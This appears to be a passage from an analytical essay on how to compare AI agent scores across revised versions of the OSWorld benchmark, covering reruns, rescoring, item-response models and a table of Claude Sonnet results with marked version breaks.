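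OpenAI's agent at 50 steps brings the number of pairs with matching step limits to seven. A least-squares line through them has a slope of 1.09 and passes very close to the origin, roughly as expected if about 8% of the original tasks had been broken and then fixed. This line is a possible way to convert scores between versions.

But the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the seven pairs fit a constant offset just as well. They also cover only scores from 27% to 45%. Extending the line down to GPT-4's 12.2% on the original gives a converted score of about 13%, with an interval from near zero to about 26%. The simple model of broken tasks gives a much narrower range for GPT-4, but because of its assumptions rather than these data.

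More reruns would help, but some are no longer possible because companies withdraw old models and outsiders can't run them after that. XLANG Lab tested several older agents in July 2025, but the oldest Claude among the single models in Yutori's copy of the table is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the first point on Anthropic's chart, from October 2024, has no matching official score on the repaired version.

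Changed websites create a different obstacle. The old OSWorld task files are still in the repository's history, so a tester could run a 2026 agent on them, but the tasks that use live websites would load the 2026 versions of those sites. The agent would fail wherever a site had changed, including on tasks that worked for agents in April 2024, so its score would be too low to compare with theirs. The same problem arises if a tester runs an old agent on the new version a year after the repair.

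Maintainers can avoid much of this trouble by running several agents on both versions when they revise a benchmark, while the models are still available and the websites are the same for both runs. XLANG Lab could already complete a full run in under an hour when it released OSWorld-Verified, so running each agent a second time would have added little work to the two months of repairs. The second run would still have measured the original OSWorld as it stood in July 2025, with many websites already broken, rather than as it was at release.

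### Comparing only the unchanged tasks

Researchers can also link versions without rerunning any agents, by comparing old and new agents' success rates only on tasks that have the same instruction, files and checker in both versions. This requires a record of which tasks each agent passed, since an overall percentage can't be broken down by task.

Comparing scores across versions also requires the tasks to have stayed the same in practice. A TripAdvisor task can have identical files in 2024 and 2026 but send the agent to a redesigned site. In July 2025, XLANG Lab added a "possibility_of_env_change" field to the task files to mark tasks likely to be affected by such changes. Anyone comparing versions could leave those tasks out first.

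It is unclear how many tasks would remain. If the July revision changed most of the 361 tasks, as Epoch AI reports, at most 180 are unchanged. By the same worst-case calculation as before, chance alone could move the score of an agent that passes half of 180 tasks by about 7 points in either direction. With only 50 tasks, it could move the score by about 14 points.

The unchanged tasks are probably easier than the repaired ones. Developers mostly reported tasks that their agents had failed, so a task that nobody reported is more likely to be one that agents could already do. If an old agent passes 40% of the unchanged tasks and a new one passes 85%, the 45-point gain is real, but it was measured on easier tasks. The gain on the repaired tasks might be larger or smaller.

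This method suits WebArena less well. WebArena-Verified requires the agent to reply in JSON on every task, so even tasks that keep their original question have a new requirement. Later comparisons within the new release should be easier, because researchers can identify unchanged tasks by the revision numbers in *WebArena Verified*.

### Rescoring stored runs with the new checker

If the maintainers changed only the checker, rescoring an old run is as good as running the agent again. Rescoring also works for models that nobody can run any more.

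A run can be rescored only if its record contains whatever the new checker examines, as WebArena-Verified's does. OSWorld's checkers often read data from inside the virtual machine, and screenshots may not show the cookie data or settings they need. To rescore such a task, the tester would need the saved files or a snapshot of the machine as the agent left it.

Rescoring can't correct for a rewritten instruction, because the stored run is a response to the old wording. In the car-rental task, the checker requires a pick-up time of noon, but the old instruction gave no time, and an old agent chose 10AM and failed. If the maintainers add noon to the instruction and leave the checker unchanged, the rescored run fails again, even though the same agent might easily have chosen noon if the user had asked for it.

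Rescoring can also make an old agent look worse than it was. An agent that changed the VS Code background with an extension did what the original instruction asked. If the new instruction allows only built-in features and the checker enforces this, the rescored run fails for breaking a rule the agent was never given. Changing a task's location causes the same problem. When XLANG Lab moved a booking task from Albion Basin to Diamond, even good runs for the old location became useless for rescoring.

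A sensible compromise is to rescore the tasks where only the checker changed, combine them with the unchanged tasks, and leave out those with new instructions or environments. How much of OSWorld could be linked this way depends on what changed in the July edits, which is disputed. XLANG Lab says it altered mainly the checkers, in which case most of the benchmark could be linked. Less than half could be if the lab rewrote most of the instructions, as Epoch AI says.

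### Fitting an item-response model

Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers in different years. One of their tools is item-response theory, which estimates an ability for each person and a difficulty for each question. The simplest version, called the Rasch model, gives the probability that an agent with ability *θ* passes a task with difficulty *d*:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *d*))

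If an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of completing the task. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the task's difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher.

A researcher could link two versions of a benchmark by assigning one difficulty to each unchanged task and two to each repaired task, one for before the repair and one for after. The agents and tasks common to both versions make it possible to place them on the same scale. The resulting trend line shows ability instead of success rate, and the effect of a repair appears as a fall in the task's difficulty.

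This allows a repair to affect agents differently. Suppose a clearer instruction lowers a task's difficulty from 1 to 0. The chance of success rises from 27% to 50% for an agent with ability 0, and from 88% to 95% for an agent with ability 3. The weaker agent gains more because the stronger one could usually do the task already.

No agent can pass a broken task, however able it is, so the task's difficulty is infinite until someone fixes it. The strongest agents then gain the most. If a researcher treats a broken task as merely very hard, the model will predict that good enough agents can pass it, and their failures will lower its estimates of their ability. Researchers should therefore find the broken tasks and remove them from the old version's data before fitting the model.

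The intentionally infeasible tasks are also a problem, because a weak agent that readily gives up, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can score higher on them than a stronger agent. A statistical model that assigns each agent a single ability level can't account for this, so a researcher would have to exclude these tasks or put them on a separate scale.

There are also few agents to learn from. Stanford's AIMS Lab reports on its OSWorld 2.0 page that it collected 1,835 results from eight agents on the benchmark's 108 tasks, fitted a Rasch model to 80% of the results and tested it on the rest. For a pass and a failure picked at random from the test results, the model gave the pass the higher chance of success about 94% of the time, which is encouraging. But one of the eight agents had the same result on every task, presumably a failure. The model can't give that agent a finite ability, since a lower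 value would always fit its results better.

Losing one of eight agents is a minor problem when all the scores come from a single version of OSWorld. Linking two versions depends on agents with comparable scores on both, and there are perhaps seven of these, so losing one could leave very little data for putting the two versions on a common scale.

### Joining whole benchmarks instead of tasks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around the shortage of task-by-task results by using only overall scores. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and their aim is to put many different benchmarks on one scale, so that a model from 2023 and one from 2025 can be compared even if they never took the same test. Their equation resembles the Rasch model:

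score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve, which turns the difference into a score between 0% and 100%. The slope *α* allows for differences in how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and excludes models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale is fixed by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one.

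The method seems well suited to OSWorld. Each version could have its own difficulty and slope, and no agent would need to be tested on both, because scores on the other 37 benchmarks would connect the models. If the capabilities of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both known from coding and mathematics tests, their scores on different versions of OSWorld give some indication of how much harder the original was.

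But Ho and colleagues appear to treat the versions as one test. Their list of benchmarks has a single entry for OSWorld, dated April 2024, and none for OSWorld-Verified. They cite Epoch AI's review of OSWorld to show that errors can limit the highest possible score, not to show that the benchmark changed.

Putting both versions under one entry gives them a single difficulty. If the repaired version is easier, models tested on it would seem slightly more capable than they are, and models tested on the original slightly less. The rule of keeping only a model's highest score from several evaluation settings could add to this error. If that rule were applied across versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would count with 35.8%, its score on OSWorld-Verified with 50 steps, instead of 28.0%, while a model tested only on the original would keep its lower score.

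The error probably has little effect on the overall trend. Each model has about seven scores on average, so OSWorld has limited influence on any one model's estimated capability. But for someone interested specifically in computer use, the other benchmarks can't cancel the error.

Separate entries would be better, but they depend on the equation correctly describing how a repair affects scores. If a repair lowers a benchmark's difficulty and leaves the slope alone, it should multiply every model's odds of passing (passes divided by failures) by the same amount. From the original to OSWorld-Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds rose by a factor of 1.42 and GTA1's by 1.37. Those factors are close for agents whose scores are 17 points apart. For OpenAI's agent at 50 steps, the factor was 0.94. The equation therefore fits two of the three agents well, and the harness may explain the third agent's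 result.

Separate entries can also give a benchmark too much weight. Ho and colleagues point out that a benchmark split into two similar halves counts twice if every model has a score on both. This would matter less for OSWorld, where most models have a score on only one version. A greater limitation is that the method excludes systems built around a model for a particular benchmark, to avoid overrating models tuned to one test. GTA1, CoAct-1 and Agent S3 are all such systems, so the method can't join the record scores on OSWorld unless its rules change. Ho and colleagues also warn that the outside results they collected, including OSWorld's, generally come from different harnesses.

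### What a joined chart should show

None of these methods can turn the published OSWorld scores into one exact trend line. A chart can still show both versions honestly if it labels each score with at least the benchmark version, test date, harness and step limit, so readers can judge the join between them. The date matters because XLANG Lab kept editing OSWorld-Verified without renaming it, though recording the exact state of the task files would be even better. The number of tasks would also help, since Xie and colleagues accept runs of either 361 or 369.

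The trend line should have a visible break where the benchmark version changes, and at least two agents, preferably one weak and one strong, should be scored on both versions. If no agent has both scores, the two parts of the line should stay unconnected.

The table below applies this to Anthropic's Sonnet models. The middle part uses the official results because one tester ran all four models with the same step limit. The last part uses Steel.dev's record of Anthropic's later tests.

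| Model | Date | Version | Harness | Step limit | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Original | Not stated | Not stated | 14.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | Original | Not stated | 100 | 28.0 |
| **Break: new version** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab's | 100 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab's | 100 | 41.4 |
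| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab's | 100 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab's | 100 | 72.1 |
| **Break: new harness** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic's, revised | 100 | 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic's, revised | 100 | 81.2 |

A single line from the first score to the last would rise by 66.3 points. Of these, 52.3 come from the three parts of the line where the benchmark version stays the same. The other 14.0 come from the two breaks between versions, where the same model was scored on both versions.

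The table has only one agent scored on both sides of each break, so each comparison needs a second agent to check it. For the change of harness, Claude Mythos Preview gained 5.8 points, from 79.6% to 85.4%, when Anthropic retested it with the revised harness. This is close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain of 6.0 points over its launch score, which suggests that an offset of about 6 points is reasonable for strong models. For the change of version, GTA1's gain of 7.9 points is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 7.6, but OpenAI's agent and the larger UI-TARS model each lost about a point. An accurate chart would show all four changes and leave the size of that break uncertain.
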